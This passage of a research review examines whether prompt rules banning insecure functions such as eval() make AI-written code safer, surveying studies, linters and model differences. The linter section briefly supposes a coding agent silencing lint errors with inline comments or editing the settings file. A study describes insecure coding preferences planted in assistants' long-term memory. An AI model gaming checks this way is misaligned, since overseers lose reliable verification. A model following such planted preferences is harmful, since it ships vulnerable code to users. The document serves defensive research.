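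The wording of the task itself may also affect security. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues removed one phrase at a time, such as a condition or an adjective, from 150 program descriptions, producing 12,960 prompts across C, Java and Python. Three open-weight models wrote a program for each prompt, and the analyser CodeQL checked the results. None of the descriptions contained explicit security instructions, so the experiment did not test prohibitions.

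The clearest differences were in Python. CodeQL flagged 37% to 41% of programs from the original descriptions, depending on the model, and 39% to 45% of those from the shortened ones. (The paper's table shows this increase, but its text describes a decrease.) The range was 43% to 52% when the descriptions lacked a type of clause that can set a condition, such as "only if" or "unless", and 44% to 54% when they lacked adjective phrases, which can include words such as "valid" or "authorized". Neither type of phrase had a statistically significant effect in Python.

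Some of the larger effects may come from differences between the tasks being compared. When Cicalese and colleagues removed a phrase from the sixth sentence of a Python description, CodeQL flagged every program that two of the models wrote. But only long descriptions have a sixth sentence, and the tasks they describe may be riskier even with nothing removed. Long descriptions also produce more shortened versions, so they count for more in the average. A fairer test would compare each shortened description with its own original.

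The most striking results also came from few prompts. Removing phrases built around words such as "how" led to flagged Python code in 70% to 85% of cases, but those percentages correspond to only 27 prompts per model. A test of the `eval()` rule should keep the task description identical with and without the rule, since a lost phrase could change the result by itself.

### Evidence for each condition

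| Condition | Effect on a ban or on the code | What researchers tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely uses the forbidden thing | Little to reduce, and a slight rise is possible | Word bans in one small model | Weak |
| The model often uses it | Large reductions are possible, but many violations may remain | Word bans and broad security instructions | Good for word bans, mixed for security |
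| The rule opposes a habit | More violations | Coding rules, mostly outside security | Good for non-compliance, none for backfire |
| The model reasons first | Fewer violations | Word bans in one model, plus security reminders | Moderate, with the size uncertain |
| The answer comes soon after the ban | The forbidden word is more likely than it is much later | Word probabilities in nine models | Weak, because the reported rebound has no baseline without a ban |
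| The conversation is long | More violations of prohibitions | General rules for agents | Moderate for non-compliance, none for backfire |
| The rule is a short label instead of a sentence | No clear difference | Coding rules | Moderate |
| The prompt contains threats | More minor security warnings on one benchmark, no detectable change on another | Security of code, with no specific ban | Weak |
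| The task description loses a phrase | More flagged Python code in some cases | Security of code, with no ban | Weak |

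## Is it better to say what to do than what not to do?

A positive instruction such as "parse input with a JSON parser" has two likely advantages over "never use `eval()`". It keeps the word `eval` out of the prompt, where it could prime the model to use the function, and it gives the model an alternative.

The first advantage may be small, since suppression outweighed priming in most of the experiments on word bans. The second doesn't depend on priming. If a rule only bans `eval()`, a model that still has to turn text into a result might use `exec()` instead.

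### What the model developers advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend positive wording in some form. OpenAI tells developers to say what to do "instead of just saying what not to do", and its example of a less effective prompt is a customer-support prompt full of capitalized bans. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs (markdown is a set of symbols for formatting text). It also says that removing markdown from the prompt can reduce the amount in the answer. That would be a kind of priming by example rather than by a ban.

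Google warns that Gemini 3 models can apply a broad ban too widely. A model asked for a company's profit and told "do not infer" may fail to subtract costs from revenue. Google recommends telling the model to calculate from the supplied text and not to use outside information, which is a positive instruction followed by a narrower ban. A model could similarly over-apply "never use `eval()`" by deleting PyTorch's harmless `model.eval()`.

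Google's *Prompt design strategies* also recommends showing a model examples to follow instead of examples to avoid. That advice is relevant to rule files that illustrate a ban with bad code.

These guides give no data for their advice on wording. Anthropic describes its separate guide to Claude Code as patterns that have worked for its own teams and other engineers. Such experience has some value, but it doesn't show how much the wording matters or whether advice about formatting applies to security.

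The companies also use plenty of bans themselves. Anthropic's sample prompt for reducing markdown includes "DO NOT use ordered lists". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers a prompt that lists words and phrases for the model to avoid, including "delve", "foster" and "leverage". OpenAI presumably wouldn't recommend such a list if it usually made the model use those words more.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words such as "NEVER" for rules that must always hold, including safety rules, and to describe how to decide in matters of judgement. "Never run a visitor's text as code" is clearly a rule that must always hold, but "Never use `eval()`" is less clear because a few uses of the function are harmless.

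### A study that favours prohibitions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite of what the companies advise. The researchers collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub, a site where developers share code. They then tested rules in more than 5,000 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real bug in a Python project and pass the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent three times on each of the 500 tasks. They kept the 58 that it solved once or twice, because rules could make little difference to tasks it always or never solved.

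In the first experiment, the agent solved 50.0% of these tasks with no rules and 63.8% with either expert-written rules or rule files picked at random. Rules for the wrong kind of programming, such as web-interface rules for Python bugs, did about as well (58.6%) as rules for the right kind (56.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost any set of instructions makes the agent work more carefully. They call this "context priming", but it is a general effect and doesn't involve making a particular word more likely.

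The gain may come mostly from a baseline run that scored low by chance. In the second experiment, which had the same number of tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% over three runs with no rules, slightly more than the 59.6% average for the seven sets of rules in the first experiment. All seven sets beat that first experiment's baseline, and Zhang and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.008 for that result. But the calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, and one low baseline run would make every set of rules look good.

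### How the study judged single rules

The claim that prohibitions work better comes from a different experiment, with 18 expert rules and 35 tasks. With all 18 rules in the file, the agent solved 23 tasks (65.7%). Zhang and colleagues then removed one rule at a time and ran the tasks again. They classed a rule as helpful if the agent solved fewer tasks without it, and harmful if the agent solved more. They ignored changes of five percentage points or less, so a rule had to change the total by at least two tasks to count.

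The three helpful rules were all prohibitions. Without "do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features", the agent solved seven fewer tasks (refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does). It solved three fewer without the ban on installing new dependencies (extra packages), and two fewer without the ban on modifying unrelated files. Four rules were harmful, all of them positive instructions: read the existing tests, follow the code style, handle edge cases and preserve backward compatibility. The other 11 rules made little or no difference.

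This pattern is less striking than it sounds. Thirteen of the 18 rules were positive, so four rules picked at random would all be positive about 23% of the time. Three random rules would all be prohibitions only about 1% of the time. That is better evidence, but two of the three prohibitions in the pattern changed the result by only two or three tasks. Only the refactoring rule had a statistically significant effect, and Zhang and colleagues say it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. If they had counted only changes of more than ten points, there would have been no clear pattern.

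One of the helpful prohibitions, the ban on new dependencies, did badly in another test. Zhang and colleagues took 17 tasks that the agent normally solved and added each rule by itself. The agent failed four tasks with only this ban, compared with two when it had no rules. Four failures tied for the worst result of any rule. Prohibitions didn't come first as a group either. The agent solved 60.3% of the 58 tasks with ten safety rules, all of them prohibitions, and 63.8% with ten rules about tools and process, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

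The experiments measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether the code was secure, and they didn't compare a positive and a negative version of the same rule. The closest pair was "make minimal, targeted changes" and the ban on unrelated refactoring, which ask for nearly the same thing. The agent solved one fewer task when the first was removed and seven fewer when the second was removed. But the other rule was still in the file each time, so we can't tell how either would have done without the other.

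### Do the two positions conflict?

The companies and Zhang and colleagues are mostly talking about different kinds of rule. "Do not refactor unrelated code" rules out extra work, so an agent that obeys it can still fix the bug in the same way. "Never use `eval()`" rules out one way of doing the task itself. The model still has to calculate the visitor's sum, and the safe method takes more code. Telling the model what to do instead is therefore useful for the second kind of rule and mostly pointless for the first.

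"Parse input with a JSON parser" also differs from the positive instructions that did harm, because it only changes how the program does a step it needs anyway. Reading the tests and handling edge cases are extra jobs, which Zhang and colleagues suggest compete with the main task for the agent's attention.

The ban on new dependencies is more like the `eval()` rule, because a package is sometimes the easiest solution to a problem. That might explain why the ban seemed to help in one experiment and hurt in another, but so few tasks changed that the difference could also be due to chance.

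So it is consistent to use prohibitions to limit what an agent touches and to give it a replacement whenever a rule bans a tool. The study's advice to prefer "do not" over "do" isn't evidence for banning `eval()` without offering an alternative.

### Supplying security requirements

A developer can also describe what must be true of the finished program and let the model choose the method. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested this with requirements from a security manual that Farinha had written. Software matched words in each task to parts of the manual and returned a list of requirements, such as "general validation of external input". The list contained no code, and the software had no access to the tests.

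The first experiment used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on 59 Python tasks. The share of tasks where the code passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. Results improved on 23 tasks and got worse on three, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

However, the number of programs that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed every test of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

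A general requirement can lead to a specific protection, as it did in a task to write a function that finds the number at a given position in the Fibonacci sequence. With the requirements, the model made the function reject any position above 100,000. Without them, it set no limit, and when a test used position 10¹⁵, the program ran until the testing software stopped it after a minute. An AI judge scored the security tests and passed both versions. It also passed every security test on two other tasks where the code had not run at all, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

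Farinha also used BaxBench, which attacks the programs instead of asking a judge. Its 28 applications went through three runs, one with Claude Opus 4.5 and two with Claude Code in different frameworks. Each run compared the requirements with no security advice and with BaxBench's own strongest reminder, which names the weaknesses that the benchmark will test for and asks the model to avoid them. Adding the three runs together gives these totals out of 84:

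| Prompt | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| No security advice | 73 | 51 |
| Security requirements | 58 | 49 |
| Named weaknesses to avoid | 67 | 58 |

The requirements made the working programs more secure but left fewer of them working, so the final column hardly changed. The reminder that named the weaknesses to avoid did better. The comparison favors the reminder, because only the reminder drew on knowledge of the tests, and the runs are too small to be conclusive. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a model does better when the prompt avoids mentioning what could go wrong. In one application, none of the 41 requirements covered regular expressions (search patterns) that take an extremely long time to run. The program written with those requirements failed the test for that weakness, while the program whose prompt had named the weakness passed.

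Farinha looked into why the stricter programs failed. Some did what a security specialist would want. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another refused to start with the short secret key the benchmark supplied. A third rejected a request because it contained a field that wasn't in the specification, which could also annoy real users of an existing service. Other programs contained mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression. A model told to avoid `eval()` in a calculator could easily make the same mistake.

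### A specification with bans in it

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a fixed 267-word text describing how software for banks, hospitals and insurers should behave. Five models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote programs for 50 tasks with and without this text. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis method before starting and ruled out regenerating any program because of a bad result.

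Nine automated checks found 148 flaws without the text and 23 with it. Among 250 pairs of programs, the version with the text had fewer flaws in 95 pairs, more in five, and the same number in the rest. Dhuri wrote both the text and the checks, but medium- and high-severity warnings from Bandit, an independent scanner, also fell from 53 to 11.

The experiment can't show whether positive or negative wording works better, because the text mixes requirements, replacements and prohibitions. It requires storing money as `decimal.Decimal` or as whole cents and forbids binary floating point, which introduces small rounding errors. For passwords, it requires slow, salted hashes (for example, `hashlib.scrypt`), which make stolen passwords hard to recover, and forbids plain text and fast hashes.

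It does show that large improvements can occur alongside prohibitions. Flaws in handling money fell from 66 to 8, even though the text mentioned the forbidden format. It may have helped that these rules describe the bad practice in ordinary words and give the exact code name only for the good one. A rule against `eval()` could likewise forbid programs that "run input as code" and name `json.loads()` as the alternative.

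Dhuri did not test whether the programs worked, so they may have had the same problems as Farinha's. Dhuri also did not compare the text with a neutral one of the same length, which might have produced some of the improvement by itself. The text came right before the task in a single request. Dhuri plans to test it in an AGENTS.md file, where everything else an agent reads could weaken its effect.

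According to Dhuri, researchers at ETH Zurich found that instruction files did not generally improve agents' success and raised costs by more than 20%. Dhuri argues that this is because most such files describe how a team works and contain little about what the code must do. That is plausible, but Dhuri's results don't confirm it because the two studies measured different things.

### Four ways to write the eval() rule

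The rule could take any of these forms:

| Form | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | "Never use `eval()`." | The model uses `exec()` or another unsafe substitute |
| Ban with replacement | "Never use `eval()`. Use `ast.literal_eval()` instead." | The replacement doesn't suit the task |
| Replacement only | "Parse input with a JSON parser." | The model uses `eval()` when the input isn't JSON |
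| Required property | "Treat outside input as data. No part of it may run as code." | The model misjudges which input is from outside or what would run it |

A rule that only bans `eval()` is the easiest to check, because a program can search the syntax tree for calls to it. It is also the easiest to follow without making the code safer. Naming `eval()` may prime the model to use it, and the rule doesn't help the model with the harder task of writing a safe alternative.

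Naming a replacement helps, but only if it suits the task. If a rule file for the whole project includes "use `ast.literal_eval()` instead", a model could write a calculator that fails on ordinary sums, or it could detect the problem and not follow the rule. The rule should specify what kind of input the replacement is for.

The third form avoids the word, but it doesn't forbid anything. A visitor's sum isn't JSON, so the instruction arguably doesn't apply to the calculator, and a model could still use `eval()` there. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a program without a JSON parser may be safe.

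A rule that states a required property covers the most cases. It rules out `exec()` and SymPy's `sympify()` as well as `eval()`, and it permits a harmless call on text that the programmer wrote. But it relies on the model's judgement, and in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, misleading names in the code could distort that judgement. The rule should therefore define outside input. Testing for the property also requires trying an attack, because searching the code for a single name can't confirm it.

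A project that contains a calculator could combine the forms:

```text
Text from visitors, files and the database is data.
Never run any part of it as code.
- Read JSON with json.loads().
- For arithmetic, parse the expression and allow only
  numbers, brackets and the operators + - * /.
- Do not use eval() or exec() on this text, because they
  would run whatever a visitor sends.
```

The arithmetic line also blocks `10**10**10`, since it doesn't allow powers. The last line gives a reason, as Anthropic recommends. In Anthropic's example, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than the same ban with an explanation that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A reason may also help the model recognize that `sympify()` is a problem even though the rule doesn't name it.

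A developer worried about priming could delete the last line. The rest of the rule would still forbid the dangerous behaviour, and a separate program could look for the two functions by name.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

A linter is a program that reads code and reports patterns that a team has decided to ban. ESLint, a popular linter for JavaScript, has a rule called `no-eval`. JavaScript has other ways of running text as code, and two more ESLint rules cover some of them:

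```js
export default [{
  rules: {
    "no-eval": "error",
    "no-implied-eval": "error",
    "no-new-func": "error"
  }
}];
```

The second rule catches text passed to timers such as `setTimeout()`, which can run that text as code. The third catches `new Function()`, which builds a function from text. Because the setting is "error", ESLint reports a failure when it finds any of these, and a team can configure its project to reject code that fails.

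A linter that flags `eval()` reduces the harm if a written rule backfires. Suppose "never use `eval()`" raised the share of programs that call it from 10% to 12%. Without a linter, the extra 2% might reach users. With one, they would be sent back for repair, which would take some additional time and computing.

However, the agent must not be able to disable the linter's rules. A comment in the code can switch off an ESLint rule for a single line, and an agent trying to make an error disappear might add one. Running ESLint with `--no-inline-config` makes it ignore such comments. An agent with access to the settings file could also remove the rule, so the final check should use a copy of that file that the agent can't edit.

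OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide recommends telling coding agents to run linters and tests after making changes. This lets the agent fix mistakes early, but as with any instruction, the agent might not follow it. An automatic check before the team accepts the code runs whether or not the agent does this.

Like a ban on named functions, a linter still misses alternatives that its rules don't cover. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, includes a module called `vm` that can execute text as code, but the `no-eval` rule doesn't report it. Broader security analysers look for more patterns and sometimes trace where the text came from, but they also raise more false alarms.

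### Giving the findings back to the model

Analysers can also help a model write better code in the first place. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 1,126 real requests that had led ChatGPT to write code with security warnings. Each request had four versions. One was close to the original. The others told the model to act as a security researcher, warned it that the code had a security issue, or listed the specific problems that the analyser OpenGrep had found.

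The list of findings gave the lowest risk score for most of the models and was the most consistent of the four. Telling the model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably help. This fits BRACE, in which naming the likely weaknesses worked much better than asking generally for secure code.

The evidence is weaker than that ranking suggests, because the score is the average severity of the warnings, with severe flaws counted as five and minor ones as one. A program with one severe flaw scores 5. If it also had four minor flaws, it would score 1.8, although it would be a worse program. The difference between the list of findings and the original request was also not statistically significant. The security-researcher version differed significantly from both, but no other differences were significant.

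The experiment didn't quite test feedback, either. The findings appear to describe code that ChatGPT had written earlier, so the newer models were shown errors in another model's code before they had written any themselves. OpenGrep also supplied the findings and scored the results, which favours a model that learns to pass OpenGrep's checks.

In real use, the analyser would scan the model's own program and return something like "line 12 passes user input to `eval()`". That message names the forbidden function too, so it could in theory prime the model to use it again. But it also identifies the exact line, and the next scan will show whether the model has removed the call.

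The greater danger is that a repaired program passes the scan but doesn't work, as was common with PromSec. Each round of repairs should therefore include the functional tests, so that a program with the calculator deleted fails. An attack like the `whoami` request from BaxBench would also catch a model that removed `eval()` but passed the visitor's text to something else the scanner doesn't detect.

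## Why do results differ from one model to another?

The same rule in a prompt can make one model's code safer but fail to improve another's, or even make it less safe. At least four differences could explain this: how often the model writes the insecure pattern without the rule, how well it handles negation, what it learned in training about security and about which instructions to follow, and which coding tool it works in.

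### Different baseline rates

If a rule against `eval()` halves the odds of the function appearing in any model's code, a model that uses it in 50% of programs would drop to about 33%, and one that uses it in 2% would drop to about 1%. A test with a few hundred programs would show a clear benefit for the first model and probably nothing for the second, even though the rule halved the odds for both.

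Differences in baseline rates can't explain why an instruction would help one model and harm another, because an instruction that halved every model's odds of writing a flawed program would lower every model's rate. Chang and colleagues seemed to find such opposite effects when they added their one-sentence ban on vulnerabilities to tasks with misleading names. In OpenCode, the odds of a flawed program fell to a seventh of what they were without the ban for Gemma 4 31B, and nearly doubled for the related model Gemma 4 26B.

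This table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the weakness, first without the sentence and then with it:

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 15.0 → 20.0 | 16.4 → 17.1 | 12.1 → 16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.0 → 34.0 | 24.1 → 21.2 | 13.7 → 11.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 30.8 → 20.8 | 25.0 → 29.0 | 23.8 → 18.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.1 → 20.9 | 30.0 → 37.5 | 22.2 → 24.4 |
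| Gemma 4 26B | 47.5 → 62.5 | 12.3 → 12.3 | 12.5 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.0 → 30.0 | 30.0 → 15.5 | 11.8 → 15.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 12.7 → 11.8 | 24.0 → 25.0 | 11.0 → 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.0 → 0.0 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 12.0 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.0 → 9.0 | 12.2 → 15.6 | 25.0 → 11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0 → 0.0 | 33.3 → 34.4 | 8.8 → 10.0 |

A high starting rate left room for bigger changes but did not determine their direction. Among the eight combinations that started at 30% or more, the rate fell in four and rose in four.

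### Two related models in one tool

The two Gemma models come from the same company and generation and received the same sentence in the same tool, but they did not receive the same tasks, so their results are not a controlled comparison. Chang and colleagues prepared the misleading files separately for each combination of model and tool, and kept a file once that model had written the weakness in a trial run in that tool. The percentages fit 40 attempts for each Gemma model, probably ten at each of about four files.

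Other runs, without the added sentence, show how much the files matter. On the command-injection tasks prepared for Gemma 4 31B in OpenCode, Gemma 4 31B wrote the weakness in 90% of attempts and Gemma 4 26B never did. On the weak-cryptography tasks prepared for Gemma 4 31B, both models wrote the weakness every time.

The fall for Gemma 4 31B is probably real, at least on the files it was tested on, because all three weaknesses became rarer. Command injection fell from 90% to 20%, unsafe deserialization from 55% to 15%, and weak cryptography from 100% to 70%. The rise for Gemma 4 26B could be chance, as noted earlier, and its rate did not change in the other two tools. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the sentence helped Gemma 4 31B on a few files, but it doesn't reliably show that the sentence harmed Gemma 4 26B.

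Comparing the two models also can't isolate the effect of size, because they differ in design too. The number in each model's name is its count of parameters (the values a model learns in training), in billions. Gemma 4 26B uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

The four Qwen models allow a better comparison by size, and they show no steady trend. The smallest got slightly worse in all three tools, while the largest improved in OpenCode and got worse in the other two.

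Of the ten models, only Qwen 3.5 4B moved in the same direction in all three tools. Nine models changed in every tool, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, about two of the nine would move in the same direction in all three by chance. The table therefore gives no sign that a model has a fixed tendency to respond well or badly to the sentence.

### What the coding tool adds

A coding tool supplies its own instructions, influences which files the model reads and determines how the model edits them. Without the added sentence, Gemma 4 31B produced the targeted weakness in 75.0% of attempts in OpenCode, 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex. With it, the rate was lower in OpenCode and Claude Code and slightly higher in Codex.

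Chang and colleagues also ran Qwen 3.5 27B in three more tools. With the sentence, its rate fell from 56.0% to 35.0% in Aider and from 22.5% to 17.5% in OpenHands, but rose from 25.0% to 29.0% in Claude Code. Each tool again had its own set of files, which may account for some of the difference between tools.

The table shows falls for seven of the ten models in OpenCode, compared with three in Claude Code and three in Codex. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than the borderline p-value of about 0.06 suggests, because that calculation treats the 30 results as independent, and they come from the same ten models.

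A model can also appear safe because it works badly in a tool. In Codex, Gemma 4 26B produced the weakness in 12.5% of all attempts, but the scanners could analyse only about three attempts in eight, and 33.3% of those had the weakness. Failed attempts therefore account for some of the low rates in Codex.

The average rate across the 30 combinations rose from 22.3% to 27.7% when the developers' prompts were in Traditional Chinese instead of English. This 5.4-point increase was larger than the 3.1-point decrease from the security sentence.

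### Does the model matter more than the wording?

Deaconu and colleagues tested different styles of persuasion in prompts and concluded that the choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. They measured this with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors. On real software problems, the model explained about 11% of the variation in whether the code was correct and 13% of the variation in its maintainability score. Prompt style had no statistically significant effect on either.

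The model mattered less for security, explaining about 4% of the variation in security warnings on those problems, and prompt style again had no detectable effect. On programming puzzles, prompt style explained 1.5% of the variation in correctness and 2% in warnings. Deaconu and colleagues don't report how much of either the model explained, so their conclusion is less certain for the puzzles.

The rankings also changed with the task. Code from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, produced more security warnings than most on the puzzles but the fewest on the real problems. The real-problem result covers only successful fixes, and these may have been on easier tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had few successes there, and it wrote valid Python in only 28% of its attempts, compared with 57% for the best model.

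Models can differ widely in how many security warnings their code produces and still respond similarly to an instruction. For example, one model might produce twice as many warnings as another under every prompt, while a threat in the prompt raises both counts by a tenth. To find out whether the threat affects the models differently, researchers have to test for an interaction between model and wording. Deaconu and colleagues found no significant interaction for security warnings on either set of tasks. They found one for correctness on the puzzles, where the effect of the wording depended on both the model and the difficulty of the problem.

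The overall difference between models matters most to a developer choosing one. The interaction between model and rule is more relevant to whether rules backfire, but measuring it takes much more data.

### Different skill with negation

Models still make basic mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* reports that recent open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. One such answer was "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that makes this mistake might also ignore the "never" in a rule such as "never use eval()".

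Larger models have not always handled negation better. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of the time were less sensitive to negation, and the smallest version of GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, did best on one of the tests. This is probably because larger models had memorized more facts, which made them more likely to give the usual answer despite the negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), only training models to follow instructions reduced this problem. The same paper found that accuracy could change dramatically depending on whether a negation was a prefix, such as "un-", or the separate word "not".

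In their experiment on ironic rebound, Mann and colleagues report brief rebound in the smaller models and stronger, longer rebound in mid-sized ones. But the two models with 20 billion parameters had the highest and lowest average rebound of the nine tested. Averaged over the three kinds of intervening text, rebound was about 3.6 bits in GPT-NeoX-20B and 0.1 bits in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. GPT-NeoX-20B dates from 2022 and was not trained to follow instructions, so training may explain the gap better than size. Mann and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b's synthetic training data or its design could be responsible. As before, high rebound on this measure is not evidence of backfire.

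Mann and colleagues also compared the probability that each model gave to a neutral and a negative statement about the same thing. The gap was 11.3 bits for Llama 3 8B and 10.1 for Bloom-560M, a model one-fourteenth its size, but only 5.7 for GPT-NeoX-20B. The smallest gaps were in gpt-oss-20b and Pythia-410M. Rebound tended to last longer in models with wider gaps, but the correlation was about 0.44, which could easily arise by chance across nine models. A wide gap may also mean only that neutral statements are more common in ordinary text, not that the model understands negation well.

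### Did models endorse what the prompt forbade?

The most alarming figures about negation come from an experiment on ethics. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, it found that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time, and 100% of the time when the negation is more complicated. The experiment did not measure whether prohibiting an action makes a model more likely to do it.

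Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The proposal took one of four forms:

- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
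- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

In Elkins and Chun's study, the models gave opinions about someone else's choice. They wrote no code, and no prompt forbade them to do anything. Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether models obey instructions.

The scoring also needs explaining. If a model disagreed with "he should not rob the store", the researchers counted that as endorsing the robbery. Converting their scores back into answers gives a different picture:

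| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Scored as endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models | 24% | 23% | 77% |
| 8 American commercial models | 25% | 66% | 34% |
| 4 Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 21% |

The small open models disagreed with about three-quarters of the proposals, however the sentence was worded. They seriously mishandled "not", but they did not favor forbidden actions. The 100% figure comes from the fourth form of the sentence, where disagreeing could simply mean that the daughter should be saved.

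Elkins and Chun had people read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations. The scoring had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 of the 102 were not. Under the negated wordings, 32% to 36% of responses in every group truly endorsed the action, so the gap between open and commercial models almost disappeared. But the explanation contradicted the decision in 32% of responses from small open models, compared with 3% to 5% in the other groups.

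The comparison doesn't show that being open makes a model worse. The four models in the open group had 1 to 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, an open model in the Chinese group, did much better. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit with the same wordings and scoring, found that the three groups gave similar answers when the wording used "should" but diverged when it was negated. That is evidence against different baselines as the cause, but the audit's scoring has the same weakness.

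Skill with negated sentences may also be a poor guide to whether a model obeys a ban. Gemma 3 4B was the third most unstable of the 16 models in the ethics experiment. Yet it followed the Taboo ban well, and its Python code became much safer when the prompt named the likely weaknesses, though not when the prompt only asked for secure code.

### Different training, or a different memory?

Companies train models to write safer code and to give some instructions priority over others. Differences in this training could easily change how a model responds to a security rule, but researchers outside the companies can rarely isolate the effect, because they would need versions of one model that differed only in that part of the training.

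The causes are hard to separate, as a study of ChatGPT and Gemini illustrates. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined assistants that store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. The researchers had each assistant store an insecure preference, such as using `eval()` on user input "for ease of debugging". They then chose 29 Python tasks for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini on which the assistant had written vulnerable code only with the preference stored. They tried to counteract the preference by adding a general request to consider the risks and write the code securely, either to the prompt or to the assistant's memory.

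| Assistant | Measure | Insecure preference only | Request added to the prompt | Request added to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Vulnerable | 53.4% | 29.0% | 21.8% |
| ChatGPT | Working | 77.8% | 61.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini | Vulnerable | 53.8% | 20.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini | Working | 75.4% | 69.4% | 76.6% |

(The figures average the chance of at least one vulnerable, or one working, program in one, two and three attempts.)

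The request helped both assistants, but it worked better when stored in memory for ChatGPT and when included in the prompt for Gemini. The difference between memory and prompt was only about two tasks for ChatGPT and five for Gemini over three attempts. The request also reduced the amount of working code more in ChatGPT than in Gemini. In one case, ChatGPT added a list of permitted packages that made valid tests fail.

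The results may differ because of the memory system in the surrounding tool rather than how the models treat security. Chen and colleagues say that Gemini may retrieve stored entries by matching keywords with the current prompt. A stored general request for security shares few words with a task such as reading a file, so Gemini might often have failed to retrieve it.

The two assistants behaved much more alike when the researchers put the insecure preference directly into the prompt. The vulnerability rate rose by 8.3 points for ChatGPT and 7.0 for Gemini when the preference was in the user's message, and by 7.4 and 8.0 points, respectively, when it was in the system prompt. These figures are no evidence that the two models differ in how they prioritize user messages and system prompts.

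Another part of the study comes close to testing a prohibition that names a function. The researchers first stored a preference for an insecure function, such as `hashlib.sha1()`, an outdated way of fingerprinting data. They then told the assistant to remember that the user preferred *not* to use it. ChatGPT replaced the old entry every time. Gemini always kept the old entry and added the new one, so its memory contained the function's name twice. Even so, Gemini's vulnerability rate returned to roughly what it had been with no stored preference.

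In Gemini, a mild negative instruction cancelled most or all of the effect of a positive one, despite repeating the function's name. This is evidence that suppression can outweigh priming in code. But Chen and colleagues did not store the negative preference by itself and compare the result with an empty memory, so they did not test for backfire.

### From one version to the next

In that study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in July and August 2025. Newer models have replaced both. Much of the other evidence is also old or comes from small models. Rana's measurements of semantic pressure come from one model with 7 billion parameters, the rebound results cover models only up to 20 billion parameters, and the persuasion experiment used five older open-weight models. The ethics experiment included commercial models, but from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet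 4.5.

There is less evidence on newer models, but it is more encouraging. Andročec tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Dhuri tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both found large improvements in the models' code, but their instructions were long and mostly told the models what to do rather than what to avoid. Endor Labs tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but without a baseline.

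The most recent model in the experiment with misleading names is probably DeepSeek V4 Flash, version 0731. In Codex, the added sentence cut the model's rate of command injection from 28.3% to 5.0%, while unsafe deserialization rose from 30% to 60%. That rise is about three extra programs in ten, so it may be chance.

A newer version of a model doesn't always handle wording better. In the ethics experiment, the largest swing in Elkins and Chun's score across the four wordings was 18 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 37 for GPT-5.2. The margins of error overlap widely, so GPT-5.2 may not be less stable, but the result is no reason to assume it is more stable. Models from the same company and generation also differed, with swings of 42 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

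A new version of a model may use `eval()` less often even without a rule, which leaves the rule less to prevent. It may also follow prohibitions more reliably. Results from the old version can't show how these changes will combine to alter the rule's effect.

A coding tool's own instructions can also change while the model stays the same. Each measurement therefore applies to one version of a model in one version of a tool, and a developer who relies on it has to measure again after either changes.
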